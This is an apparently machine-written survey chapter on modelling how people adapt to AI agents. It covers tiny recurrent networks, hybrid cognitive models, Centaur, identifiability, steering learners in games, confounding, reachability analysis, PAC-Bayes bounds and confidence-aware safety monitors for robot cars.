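
### Very small networks

One way to make a network readable is to keep it small. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted networks to eight datasets of choices made by monkeys, rats, mice and people. Networks with one to four units predicted the animals' choices better than over 30 explicit models did, and larger networks did no better than these small ones.

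A network with one unit can be drawn as a graph. The horizontal axis shows how strongly the animal currently prefers one option, and the vertical axis shows how much that preference changes after each possible outcome. The lines are straight for Q-learning but were curved for the monkeys, so how fast a monkey learned depended on how strongly it already preferred an option.

A two-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices revealed a new rule in which the value of an unrewarded choice drifts towards the value of the other option instead of towards zero. Suppose the chosen option has a value of 0.2, the other has a value of 0.6, and the value moves 30% of the way. Ordinary Q-learning lowers the chosen value to 0.14, while the new rule raises it to 0.32. When the researchers added this drift to Q-learning, it predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the network did, so the formula could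 largely replace the network.

Another finding came from a two-stage task in which a first choice usually leads to one of two places and occasionally to the other, and a reward may follow. Suppose an animal picks A, ends up in the place that B usually leads to, and finds a reward. A simple reward learner repeats A, while an animal that plans using the usual routes switches to B. In several rats and mice, the network showed that such a reward made the animal nearly indifferent between A and B. None of the explicit models had included this effect.

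The drawback is that a small network needed 500 to 3,000 choices from one individual before it beat the explicit models. Ji-An and colleagues reduced this number by first training a large network on everyone's choices and then training a small one to match its predictions for one individual. For a typical mouse, 350 choices were then enough, instead of 3,000. This also made the method usable for people, who made only 150 to 200 choices each in datasets of 918 to 1,961 participants.

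People's choices required larger networks. The best had between 5 and 20 units, which is too many to draw as a graph. The researchers instead summarised each network with a regression that shows how preferences change on average, so part of the update remains unreadable. They mention disentangled networks as an option for more complex behaviour. These start with more units, but training penalises the information each unit carries, so only a few stay in use and each is easier to label.

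### Networks inside a learning rule

A hybrid model keeps the structure of an explicit rule but replaces some of its parts with neural networks. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues used hybrids to find out which assumption of Q-learning is at fault (*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, 2026). They recorded 862 people making 617,871 choices among four options, each of which paid between 1 and 100 points, with payments drifting over 150 trials. They trained each model on 80% of the people and tested it on others. Random guessing would predict 25% of choices correctly.

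| Model | What a network can learn | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Best version of Q-learning | Nothing | 60.6% |
| Flexible update | Any formula for changing a value, given the reward and the old value | 60.8% |
| Flexible update with context | The same, but the values of the other options can affect it | 65.4% |
| Separate memory | Its own record of past rewards and another of past choices | 68.3% |
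| Plain recurrent network | Everything | 68.3% |

Replacing Q-learning's linear update formula with an unrestricted network brought almost no gain, and the network learned something close to the same formula. Letting the values of the other options affect the update added 4.6 percentage points, and a separate memory of past rewards and choices added another 2.9. In partner models generally, a flexible function can't make up for information missing from its input. LILI has the same weakness with partners who remember several encounters.

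Eckstein and colleagues then examined the contents of the separate memory. Its main component reflected how sensitive the person currently was to reward size. When this component was high, people tended to repeat choices that had brought large rewards and abandon those that had brought small ones. Other components tracked the last few rewards or the average reward over the whole session. The main component also helped predict people's response times, although the model had never received them.

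This hybrid is only partly readable. Readers can tell which part handles rewards and which handles repetition, and the model adds their outputs together. But the memory is a vector of unlabelled numbers, and the researchers had to work out what it represented after training. They also needed a large dataset, since the plain network's lead over Q-learning grew with the amount of training data.

*Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters* describes a hybrid that works the other way round. It trains a network on simulated reinforcement learners, whose parameters are known, then uses it to estimate a person's parameters after every choice. A designer can see, for instance, when someone's learning rate rises. But because the network was trained only on simulated learners, it will produce a learning rate even for a person who doesn't learn by reinforcement.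 Its estimates could then mislead in the same way as those of the robot that mistook short-sighted people for far-sighted ones.

### Searching for formulas and programs

A computer can also search for the update rule directly as an equation. LaFollette and colleagues, in *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, used this method to find a nonlinear learning rule that predicted choices better than traditional models on eight of nine published datasets. A person can read both the state and the update from an equation. Success on data from other laboratories is also better evidence for a rule than a good fit to the data used to find it.

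Language models have widened this search from equations to programs, which can express rules that are awkward to write as a single equation, such as "after three failures in a row, try the option you have ignored longest". *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes how a language model writes short programs, for example in Python, and a computer runs each one and fits its parameters to human or animal choices. Castro and colleagues (2025) applied program search to both kinds of data.

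This line of work continues in two papers from November 2026, *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* and *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*.

A program's variable names can be misleading. A language model may call a variable "confidence" because similar code does, while the fitted program uses it to count recent repetitions. Readers can check the arithmetic line by line, but the name is only a guess about what happens in a person's mind. Many programs may also predict the recorded choices about equally well yet suggest quite different explanations.

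### Centaur and its critics

Centaur is a language model that Binz and colleagues (2025) trained further on the results of psychology experiments. Pirolli (2025) reports in *Not Even Wrong* that the data contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and that Centaur predicted behaviour better than every specialised model it was compared with. It takes tasks as text, so nobody has to translate a new experiment into numbers first. This is attractive to designers because one partner model might cover many kinds of task.

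Researchers disagree about what Centaur has learned. Binz and colleagues first presented it as a unified model of human cognition, then softened that claim in the final paper. Pirolli argues that, even so, Centaur leads away from such a model and towards one that unifies behaviour but leaves out cognition. On this view, Centaur can predict that people will switch after a reward without containing anything that corresponds to their reasons for switching.

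*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a related criticism using the two-stage task. It proposes a ratio that compares how closely a model's behaviour resembles people's with how far the model respects the limits that theories place on human learning. A ratio above 1 indicates that the model relies on resemblance. Centaur's average score on this task means that it typically gave about 60% probability to the choice a person made. This is better than guessing, but it leaves plenty of room for models that work differently.

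Binz and colleagues' best evidence against this criticism is a simulation in which Centaur played the two-stage task by itself. Some people in this task mostly repeat rewarded choices, others plan based on where each first choice usually leads, and many do a mixture. Centaur's simulated players covered the same range in similar proportions, which a model that had learned only to copy a typical person would not have done. This result concerns only behaviour, so it doesn't show whether Centaur produces that behaviour the way people do.

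How Centaur works matters to an agent designer once the agent creates situations that are missing from the 160 tasks, because a model that learns the way people do should generalise better than one that has memorised what usually happens. Otherwise, the designer may care only whether its predictions are right.

Centaur has neither a readable state nor a readable update. A language model can produce reasons in words, and *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* trains one to generate verbal theories of people's choices. These theories are easy to read, but a theory is a faithful explanation only if changing its stated reason would also change the prediction.

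### Does better prediction mean better influence?

A model can predict a person's choices well and still be useless to an agent trying to influence them. Suppose a person repeats their last choice 80% of the time. A model that always predicts a repeat is then right 80% of the time, which may be better than a poorly fitted learning rule. But its predictions don't depend on rewards, so an agent can't use it to work out how a reward would change the person's next choice.

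A model's errors can also be confined to situations that are rare in ordinary records but that an agent would create. Suppose people become suspicious of a button that has paid five times in a row and stop pressing it. If the button normally pays 25% of the time, five payments in a row occur about 1 time in 1,000, so a model that misses this reaction loses at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary records. An agent that tries to win people over with five payments in a row would trigger the error every time.

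Researchers usually test predictions one choice at a time, giving the model the person's real history before each one. An agent that plans ahead doesn't have that history yet, so it has to predict a series of choices, each based on its earlier predictions. Eckstein and colleagues came closer to this by letting their models play the task without any human choices. On average, people chose the same option 6.9 times in a row. The model with a flexible update did so 4.5 times, and the model with a separate memory did so 7.5 times, which was not significantly different from people. People were also more likely to repeat a choice when its rewards were rising. The model with a separate memory reproduced this pattern, but the one with a flexible update produced the opposite. An agent that relied on the flexible update would therefore have mispredicted how people respond to rising rewards.

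Influencing people's choices doesn't always require a predictive model. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe the hand-written script that won Dan and Loewenstein's competition. It has no fitted model of how people learn from rewards and relies only on the idea that people like regular patterns. The script first rewards every second press of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth. If the person tries the other option, the pattern stops until they return to the target. The 262 people tested with this script chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as those tested with Dezfouli and colleagues' agent under the same limits on rewards.

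This also lost them rewards. They collected only about as many as random choices would have earned, and those who split their choices more evenly collected more. *Behind RaCaS*, an account of how the script came about, reports that the designers' best fixed schedule, which ignored what people chose, had reached about 64%. Reacting to the person may therefore have added about 6 percentage points, although the two schedules were also based on different ideas.

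The script's designers reached this result with an idea they got from watching colleagues play, many of whom said they had worked out the pattern. Dezfouli and colleagues reached it without such an insight, but they needed records from 484 people. They could also use the same procedure for three quite different tasks. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that models based only on learning from rewards may be incomplete. If so, a network would need records that contain patterns to learn people's attraction to them.

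A fair comparison would fit Q-learning, a hybrid and a plain neural network to the same people's data, train one agent against each model, and test how well all three agents influence new people. None of these studies did this. Eckstein and colleagues' models would suit this comparison because they differ in accuracy by known amounts and the researchers know which assumption accounts for each difference.

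## What interaction data can reveal, and how much of it is needed

Two models can predict every recorded choice equally well and still make different predictions about what people would do in a new situation. More data of the same kind may or may not distinguish them. A partner's rule is identifiable from a given kind of data if every rival rule under consideration gives a different probability to at least one possible record. If two rules give the same probability to every possible record, no record can distinguish them, however long it is.

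### Two rules that behave alike

In a simple matching game, an ego agent and its partner each pick an option at the same time each round and score when their picks match. One kind of partner copies the ego agent's last move. Another stays with its option after a match and switches after a mismatch.

With two options, these partners always behave identically. After a match, both repeat the option that matched. After a mismatch, the only other option is the one the ego agent has just picked, so switching and copying are the same move. An agent that will only play this game doesn't need to know which rule its partner follows, since both rules lead to the same plan.

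The difference appears with three options. Suppose both players have been picking option 1, and the ego agent moves to option 2 and stays there. A copier follows in the next round. If the other partner switches to a random other option after each mismatch, it has an even chance of landing on option 2 each round and takes two rounds on average. With ten options it would take nine rounds on average, while a copier would still take one. Even a million rounds of the two-option game therefore can't show how fast an agent could lead this partner in a larger game. A neural network fitted to those rounds could predict the two-option game perfectly, but its predictions for a third option would depend on its design and starting weights.

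### Choosing a test

Records of the three-option game can show which of the two rules a partner follows only if they include mismatches, because both rules predict that the partner will stay after a match. An agent that always matches its partner therefore can't learn which rule the partner follows. To find out, it has to mismatch on purpose and give up the points for that round.

Such a test can be worthwhile. After a mismatch, a copier picks the ego agent's last option with probability 1, and a random switcher does so with probability ½. Each copied move doubles the odds in favour of copying. Starting from even odds, five copied moves make them 32 to 1, while one uncopied move rules out copying. People make mistakes, which weakens the test. If a copier wrongly picks the third option 10% of the time, five copied moves raise the odds to only about 19 to 1, and an uncopied move divides the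 odds by five.

*Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) applies the same idea to simulated neural networks that move a cursor. A decoder translates each network's activity into movement. After a network learns the task, the researchers change the decoder, so the network has to learn again. Supervised learning and reinforcement learning should change the network's activity in different ways as it relearns, so the researchers can infer from the actual changes which rule trained it.

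Real-world partners can rarely be reset after a test. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, consider a mediator who has one chance to steer a group of learners by paying them. In one example, two players can each hunt or gather. They get 5 points each if both hunt and 2 each if both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the other player gets 4. Hunting is the better choice only if the other player hunts more than two-thirds of the time, so players who both start below that level drift towards gathering. A bonus of slightly more than 2 points makes hunting better whatever the other player does, and the mediator can stop paying it once both players hunt often enough. How long that takes depends on how the players learn, which the mediator doesn't know.

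Huang and colleagues give the mediator a finite list of candidate update rules and a simulator for each. If the list is short, the mediator keeps a probability for every rule and uses these probabilities to plan payments, so a payment can be useful both for steering and for identifying the rule. This takes too much computation for a long list, so the mediator first makes payments chosen to identify the rule and then steers. Both methods assume that the true rule is on the list.

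### The cost of flexibility

A designer who can't write such a list needs a more flexible model. For the three-option game, the most flexible model is a table with one row for each recent history. Each row gives the probabilities of the partner's three possible next moves. These add up to 1, so each row has only two numbers to estimate.

With one round of memory, the table covers 9 combinations of the two players' moves and has 18 free probabilities. With two rounds it has 162, and with three it has 1,458. The rule "copy with probability c, otherwise pick one of the other options at random" has only one parameter. A few dozen rounds give a fair estimate of c, but the partner may not follow that rule.

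This is the trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains however much data there is, because the model can't represent the partner. Variance is the error from fitting chance patterns in a small sample. Suppose a partner repeats the ego agent's last move 80% of the time after a match and 50% of the time after a mismatch. The table shows the expected squared error of three models' estimates of that probability, assuming the recorded rounds cover the nine combinations of moves evenly.

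| Model | Parameters | Error after 45 rounds | Error after 180 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probability for all situations | 1 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| A separate probability for each of the nine combinations | 9 | 0.044 | 0.011 |
| One probability after a match and one after a mismatch | 2 | 0.009 | 0.002 |

The one-parameter model is wrong about this partner, but it makes smaller errors than the nine-parameter model until there are about 88 rounds of data. The two-parameter model does better than both because it includes the only distinction that matters for this partner.

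A neural network can sometimes find such distinctions by itself. A network with five hidden units that receives the last three rounds as input has 113 weights, compared with the table's 1,458 probabilities. Another round of memory adds 30 weights to the network but would make the table nine times as large. The network needs fewer parameters because it uses the same hidden units for every history, so what it learns from one history also changes its predictions for similar ones. This helps if similar histories lead to similar reactions, but does little for a partner who responds only to one exact sequence of moves.

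The number of weights in a network is only a rough guide to how much data it needs, because training can stop early or penalise large weights. Even so, Ji-An and colleagues' tiny networks needed hundreds of choices per individual to beat explicit rules.

### Which partners an agent can learn about

Theorists studying how much an agent can learn about a partner who adapts to it need a suitable measure of success. Ordinary regret compares the agent's return with what another policy would have earned against the partner's actual behaviour, even though the partner might have responded differently to that policy. Policy regret accounts for this by comparing the agent's return with what it would have earned by using the best single policy from the start, with the partner adapting to that policy.

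*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) proves that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every adaptive partner. For instance, a partner might decide after the first round whether ever to cooperate. An agent that makes the wrong first move then loses in every later round, whatever it learns. For partners who remember only the last m rounds, the paper's remedy is to repeat each action for a block of more than m rounds. If the partner remembers three rounds and each block lasts 30, about 27 rounds of each block show how the partner responds to that action alone, but 3,000 rounds then provide only 100 trials.

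*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends this to encounters with several steps, where a partner with a short memory is no longer necessarily easy to learn. If the partner's rule can change from one encounter to the next, the number of encounters an agent needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps in each. Even a partner with a fixed rule and a memory of one encounter can force the agent to try a large share of all its policies. With two actions, three states and five steps, there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, policies that pick a definite action in each state at each step. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for a partner whose fixed rule depends on a secret sequence of actions, like a combination lock. If the sequence has eight actions, each chosen from three, there are 6,561 possible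 sequences.

Learning becomes feasible if the partner is also consistent, meaning that it responds similarly to similar policies. For such partners, Nguyen-Tang and Arora give algorithms whose policy regret grows with the square root of the number of encounters, so the average regret per encounter halves when the encounters quadruple. Neural networks rely on much the same assumption when they share weights between histories. This assumption seems reasonable for many people, but it fails for anyone who ignores a small provocation and reacts strongly to a slightly larger one.

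Steering a partner requires assuming more than that it is a no-regret learner, meaning that its average loss compared with the best fixed action shrinks towards zero. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) shows this with a game in which the partner has one of two possible sets of payoffs. The ego agent's target is what it could earn by committing to the best fixed mix of actions and letting the partner respond. Whatever the ego agent does, some no-regret partner makes it fall short of this target by a constant amount per round in one of the two cases. This is possible because no-regret partners can follow so many different learning rules that their behaviour need not reveal their payoffs.

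The agent can reach its target if it knows more about the update rule. Zhang and colleagues prove this for partners who have two actions and improve their payoff with every update, and for a type of gradient learner with known step sizes. The agent spends a small part of the game estimating the partner's payoffs, then commits to a mix of actions that leaves a margin for error. Suppose the partner picks left only if the agent plays its first action at least 60% of the time, and the agent wants to play that action as little as possible. Playing it exactly 60% of the time would be ideal, but if the agent estimates the threshold slightly too low, the partner picks right. Playing it 65% of the time gives up a little payoff but is much safer.

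According to *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), someone who can pay no-regret learners can discover their preferences without knowing their algorithms. Intuitively, the payment needed to change a learner's choice shows how much it preferred the original option. A self-driving car usually can't pay other drivers, so it has to rely on assumptions about how they learn.

### Confounding in passive records

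Much interaction data comes from observing people who choose their own actions. An unrecorded factor may then affect both one player's action and the other's reaction. This confounding can make the action seem to influence the reaction when it doesn't.

For example, suppose the commuting car learns from 200 drives by human drivers, half of them in the rain. In the rain, the drivers braked gently on 80 of 100 drives, and the car behind followed 90% of the time however they braked. In dry weather, they braked gently on only 20 of 100 drives, and the car behind followed 40% of the time however they braked. Overall, the car behind followed after 80% of gentle stops and 50% of abrupt ones. A model without the weather as an input would estimate that gentle braking makes the car behind 30 percentage points more likely to follow, when it has no effect.

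A longer record would only increase the model's confidence in this conclusion. Recording the weather would solve the problem here, because the difference disappears when wet and dry days are analysed separately. But a designer can't record every cause, and what the people knew about each other is the hardest to record. A driver who recognises a patient neighbour may brake gently for that reason, but the neighbour would have followed however the driver braked.

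Choosing actions at random removes confounding because the action is then unrelated to the weather or the neighbour. This is another advantage of the random robot actions in Tian and colleagues' simulations.

Hong and colleagues' cooking records could be confounded because some players had instructions that their partners didn't know about. Suppose one player secretly earns a bonus for putting onions on a counter. The other player notices the onions piling up and starts carrying them to the pot, while the first player keeps adding more to earn the bonus. An agent trained on the second player's side of the game could wrongly conclude that carrying onions makes partners put out more of them.

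### Missing coverage and the planner

Even records without confounding are of little use for actions they don't contain. Coverage is the extent to which a record includes the situations and actions that matter for a plan. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) presents an algorithm that learns about the players in some rounds and steers them in others. Its coverage requirement is a known lower limit on how often each situation in the game arises. If the rarest situation arises in 1% of rounds, an agent needs about 2,000 rounds to see it 20 times.

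A planner makes gaps in coverage more harmful because it searches for whatever its model rates highest. Suppose an agent has one familiar plan worth 5 points, which its model values correctly, and 20 unfamiliar plans worth 4 points each. The model's errors on the unfamiliar plans are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest prediction among the unfamiliar plans will be about 5.9. The agent will choose an unfamiliar plan 97% of the time and lose a point each time. With only one unfamiliar plan, it would make this mistake 16% of the time. A more thorough search can therefore lead to worse decisions, even though the model is right on average.

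An agent that keeps learning will correct its estimates of the overrated plans it tries. But it never tries the plans it underrates, so those errors can last indefinitely. To correct them, the agent has to explore actions that its model predicts will do worse, rather than just collect more data by following its current plan.

### When a wrong rule beats a learned model

A simulated driving experiment shows how an explicit model can avoid this problem. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) placed a robot car ahead of a simulated human driver. Further on, two trucks blocked the middle and right lanes. The robot did best by merging into the left lane in front of the driver, who would slow down to make room.

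The explicit model assumed that the driver weighs goals such as making progress and avoiding collisions, and it learned the weights from data. The learned model was a neural network that predicted the driver's movements directly. Both began with data from a driver alone on the road. With the explicit model, the robot merged in front of the driver from the start, because the model predicted that a driver who wants to avoid collisions would make room. The network's initial data contained no examples of a driver reacting to another car, so it predicted almost no reaction, and the robot waited for the driver to pass.

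The researchers first gave the network records in which the robot drove past at a constant speed, and these showed only mild reactions from the driver. They then let the robot collect its own data, but it never merged in front of the driver, so the data had no examples of the driver making room. The network caught up with the explicit model only when the researchers added data from the best possible policy, which a real robot wouldn't have. Even then, it needed about ten times as much data as the explicit model.

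Swamy and colleagues next changed the simulated driver so that the explicit model was wrong. Some drivers had blind spots, some planned only one step ahead, and an aggressive one tried to stay in front of the robot. The network came to match the explicit model's performance in most cases but never exceeded it.

The robot did well with the explicit model partly by luck. The model overestimated how much the aggressive driver would slow down, so the robot merged. Because the robot's planner looked only a short way ahead, with accurate predictions it would not have merged and would have received a lower reward over the whole drive. In another task, a wrong prediction could just as easily make a планner that looks only a short way ahead perform worse. The researchers expect that a network with enough data of the right kind will generally do better than a wrong explicit model.

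They also chose a task meant to separate good models from bad ones. In an earlier version, the robot approached from behind and tried to get the driver to move out of its lane, and most wrong predictions still led to the correct plan. All the drivers were simulated, and they reacted within a drive but didn't learn from one drive to the next. The experiment is therefore good evidence about coverage and the amount of data needed, but it doesn't show that an explicit rule for adaptation would have the same advantage.

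### How much data the methods used

The table compares the data used by several of the main methods. For LILI, it lists the amounts from *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, where LILI had as much data as RILI.

| Method and task | Simulated partners | Human data for learning | People in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded-memory rule, carrying a table | None | Pilot with 30 people, which led to a longer memory | 69 |
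| RILI and LILI, moving target | 30,000 encounters with about 300 partners | None | None |
| RILI and LILI, tag | None | 15,000 rounds per method, played during the test | 22 |
| RILI and LILI, tower building | 10,000 rounds with three kinds of builder | None before the test | 11, with 30 rounds each per method |
| Offline RL, cooking | None | 25 games of 1,200 steps | 10 |
| Latent offline RL, cooking | None | 20 games of 1,200 steps per kitchen | The same 10 |
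| Transformer model of learning, simulated tasks | 50 recordings per task | None | None |
| Transformer model of learning, robot arm | None | Recordings of 12 people | 10 others |
| Network model of choices, two options | None | Records of 484 people | 157 others |

The tasks and units differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods. A round of tag lasted 10 time steps, so 15,000 rounds total 150,000 steps, five times as many as in the 25 cooking games. But the tag agent had to learn both the game and its partners' habits, and it saw at most one change of strategy per round.

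The agents that used the transformer and the network model of choices also practised against their fitted models. This practice requires computing time but no further human data, and it exposes the agent to every error in the model. Tian and colleagues warn that their transformer is unsuitable when data is scarce and may fail with people unlike those in the recordings.

The number of different partners matters separately from the number of encounters. The performance bound in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* makes this precise. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and the agent has stopped learning, then with probability at least 1 − δ

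average cost with new partners ≤ average cost with known partners + √( (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N )

Here N is the number of known partners, and KL measures how far the learned distribution of latent vectors has moved from its starting point. Even if KL were zero, the last term would be 0.34 for 22 partners and δ = 0.05, a third of the whole scale. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 1,470 partners. More rounds with the same 22 people would not reduce it, because N counts partners. The bound is conservative, and in simulations with 10 to 40 known partners, the actual cost with new partners stayed below it.

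## Checking a learned partner model for safety

RILI's performance bound concerns how well an agent will do on average with new partners. Before deploying an agent with people, a designer also needs to know whether its predictions are accurate, whether it stays physically safe when they are wrong, and whether its influence on people is acceptable.

An agent can pass one of these checks and fail the others. Suppose the commuting car correctly predicts that a sudden swerve would scare the driver behind into hanging back. The car may have room to swerve without a collision, but few people would accept slowing traffic this way. Conversely, a car that always keeps a very large gap can be safe even if its predictions are useless.

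### What an explicit rule permits

With an explicit update rule, a designer can work out how a partner's beliefs could develop without running any encounters. For example, the driver who uses Bayes' rule to judge whether the car is sensible or erratic starts with odds of 4 to 1 that it is sensible. With the same probabilities as before, an abrupt stop divides these odds by 10, and a drive without one multiplies them by 1.9. If the car always leaves at least four uneventful drives between abrupt stops, the odds return to at least 4 to 1 before each stop. The probability the driver assigns to the car being sensible therefore never falls below 28%, however many drives there are.

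A designer could not state this property for LILI's latent vector, because none of its numbers represents confidence. Tian and colleagues' model of human learning represents belief in a readable form, so a designer could state the property, but checking it would require computing what the transformer does with a huge number of possible histories.

Reachability analysis does such calculations systematically by finding every state that a system can reach from its starting point under any permitted sequence of inputs. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) applies it to a robot that updates its estimate of a person while watching them. The state combines the person's position with the robot's estimate, and the inputs are the person's actions. Here the robot's model of the person adapts, rather than the person's own beliefs, but the same mathematics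 would work for a person who learns by a known rule.

Suppose a robot car assigns equal probability to an oncoming car turning across its path and going straight. At each observation, the oncoming car steers hard, steers slightly or holds its course. A turning driver does these 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, and a driver going straight does them 10%, 20% and 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, hard steering multiplies the odds of a turn by 5, slight steering doubles them, and holding course divides them by 7. Hard steering also moves the oncoming car 0.4 m sideways, and slight steering 0.2 m.

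Bajcsy and colleagues left out any action that a driver with a given goal would take less than 27% of the time. With this limit, only four outcomes are possible after two observations:

| Oncoming driver's actions | Sideways movement | Robot's estimate that the car is turning |
|---|---|---|
| Hard steering twice | 0.8 m | 96% |
| Hard steering once, slight steering once | 0.6 m | 91% |
| Slight steering twice | 0.4 m | 80% |
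| Holding course twice | 0 m | 2% |

The robot doesn't have to plan for a car that has moved 0.8 m while the robot's estimate is still at 80%, because no permitted sequence leads to that state. The analysis also shows that the robot needs at least two observations to be 90% sure of a turn, and at most four if the driver only steers slightly.

Bajcsy and colleagues used the longest learning time to plan a simulated left turn at a junction. Their robot prepares for both possibilities until a branching time, then commits to one. When they guessed a branching time of 0.33 seconds and the robot started with equal probabilities for both possibilities, the smallest gap between the cars averaged −0.76 m, meaning they overlapped. With the calculated time, the gap averaged 0.55 m. The robot also finished an average of 3.4 m from its goal, compared with 6.9 m for a robot that prepared for both possibilities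 throughout.

### A proof about the wrong rule

These results hold only for drivers who behave as the analysis assumes. In the example, a driver who means to turn may hold course at first. This has a 10% probability in the model, but the analysis leaves it out. If it happens, the robot's estimated probability of a turn drops from 50% to 12.5%. If the driver steers slightly from then on, the robot needs seven observations in total to be 90% sure of a turn. A robot that relied on the proof and committed after four would be 53% sure.

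The proof about the driver's confidence has the same weakness, since it relies on uneventful drives restoring confidence at the rate given by Bayes' rule. The proof is mathematically valid, but it wouldn't apply to a driver who never forgets an abrupt stop and so loses confidence with each one, however many uneventful drives come between them.

A designer can weaken the assumptions. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) describes a robot that plans for every action that is likely enough under its belief and ignores the exact probabilities, so errors in those probabilities matter less. But the analysis can then guarantee less. If the limit in the example were 10% instead of 27%, the analysis would cover the driver who holds course at first. It would also allow for a driver who holds course for the whole period analysed, so the robot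 would have no guarantee of recognising the turn in time.

When an assumption is explicit, the designer at least knows what to test. For example, they could quickly check how often drivers hold course before turning by using recordings of real junctions. Using a learned model means assuming that the training data covered everything the agent will meet, which is much harder to test.

### RILI's bound, term by term

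The performance bound in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* takes a different approach and assumes no update rule. It comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a learned system can do on new cases than on the cases it has already met. To the average cost with the N known partners, the bound adds

√( (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N )

- KL, the latent vectors' divergence from a standard normal distribution, is zero if the networks give the same vague description of every partner, and grows as the descriptions become more definite.
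- ln(2√N/δ) is the price of being 1 − δ confident in the bound. It is fairly low, since going from 95% to 99% confidence adds only 1.6.
- 2N reflects the amount of evidence, counted in partners.

With a divergence of 5, 95% confidence and 40 partners, the top of the fraction is 5 + 5.5. Dividing by 80 and taking the square root gives about 0.36, on a scale where costs run from 0 to 1. With 1,000 partners, the same calculation gives about 0.08.

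If the average cost with 40 known partners was 0.1, the bound allows an average of up to 0.46 with new ones. Almost half of the new partners could then have the worst possible outcome, if the rest had no cost. Even with 1,000 known partners and the same average cost, up to 18% of new partners could have the worst outcome. An average can be a reasonable measure for a robot that matches blocks, but it gives little information about rare collisions.

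The bound requires frozen weights, so it doesn't cover RILI's results in the tag study or with unfamiliar simulated partners, where the networks were still training. It also holds only for a single population of partners, a condition that is easily violated. A robot tested with students may later work with older people, and even the students may behave differently after friends tell them how to outwit it.

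### What the bound leaves out

Parekh and Losey derived the bound by analogy with supervised learning. In the usual theorem, the hypothesis is the set of weights learned from the data, and the divergence measures how far those weights have moved from a starting point fixed in advance. In RILI's version, the latent vectors take the place of the weights. The networks that produce and use those vectors have also been fitted to the known partners, but the divergence doesn't measure how closely they fit those partners.

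Suppose, as an extreme case, that the policy ignores the latent vectors, which all keep the standard normal distribution, so the divergence is zero. Training tries a million policies with 40 partners and keeps the best. Each policy fails with half of all partners, independently of the others. By luck, the best one will almost certainly fail with no more than 6 of the 40, or 15%. The bound then puts its failure rate with new partners at 41% or less, although the true rate is 50%. Under the usual theorem, the search would count as a divergence of ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, and the limit would rise to 64%, which is valid because it is above the true rate.

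So the formula can't be a general guarantee when the networks are trained on the same partners used to measure the cost. The researchers' simulations used it this way, and the actual cost still stayed below the bound. But the simulated partners differed only in how far they moved round a circle, so the networks had little opportunity to memorise individuals.

A simple remedy is to train the agent with one group of partners, freeze its weights, and measure its cost with a second group. The weights then don't depend on the second group, so Hoeffding's inequality applies, with no divergence term. At 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln 20 / 2N), or 0.19 for 40 partners and 0.04 for 1,000. This bound is tighter than the original and holds for a network of any size, but it still covers only average cost in a fixed population.

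### Noticing that the model doesn't fit

An agent can also check its model while acting, and become more cautious when the model predicts badly. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, built this into a safety monitor for a car. A safety monitor lets the planner control the car until a collision is close to unavoidable, then takes over and steers away.

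To determine when to take over, the monitor computes the states from which the robot cannot guarantee avoiding a collision, whatever it does. If the other driver might do anything, this unsafe set is large and the monitor interrupts constantly. The researchers shrink the set by modeling the other driver as noisily optimal and either leading or following.

The monitor estimates β, the consistency of the driver's choices, from how well the model has predicted the driver so far. Suppose yielding is worth 1 to a driver and not yielding is worth 0. If β = 20, the chance of not yielding is about two in a billion, and the monitor can ignore it. If β = 1, the chance is 27%, and if β = 0.1, it is 48%. If a driver keeps acting against the model's predictions, the estimate of β falls and the unsafe set grows back towards its full size.

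At a simulated roundabout, this monitor took over about a fifth as often as the worst-case monitor when the driver followed the model. When a distracted driver ignored the robot, it took over almost as often as the worst-case monitor, and there were no collisions. A version that relied on the model without estimating β had collisions in 25% of its encounters with that driver. However, each test had only 20 encounters, so even a test with no collisions is consistent with a true collision rate of up to 14%.

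Detecting a bad fit also takes time. Bajcsy and colleagues calculated how quickly a robot in a simulated bookshop could detect that a person was not heading for the door, as its model assumed. Starting from even odds, the shortest possible time was 0.9 seconds in some places and 2.7 seconds in others. Detection was slower in cramped corners, where people have to make the same first moves whether or not they are heading for the door. The robot relies on the wrong model until it detects the error, so it needs to be more careful in those corners from the start.

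### Safety margins from past errors

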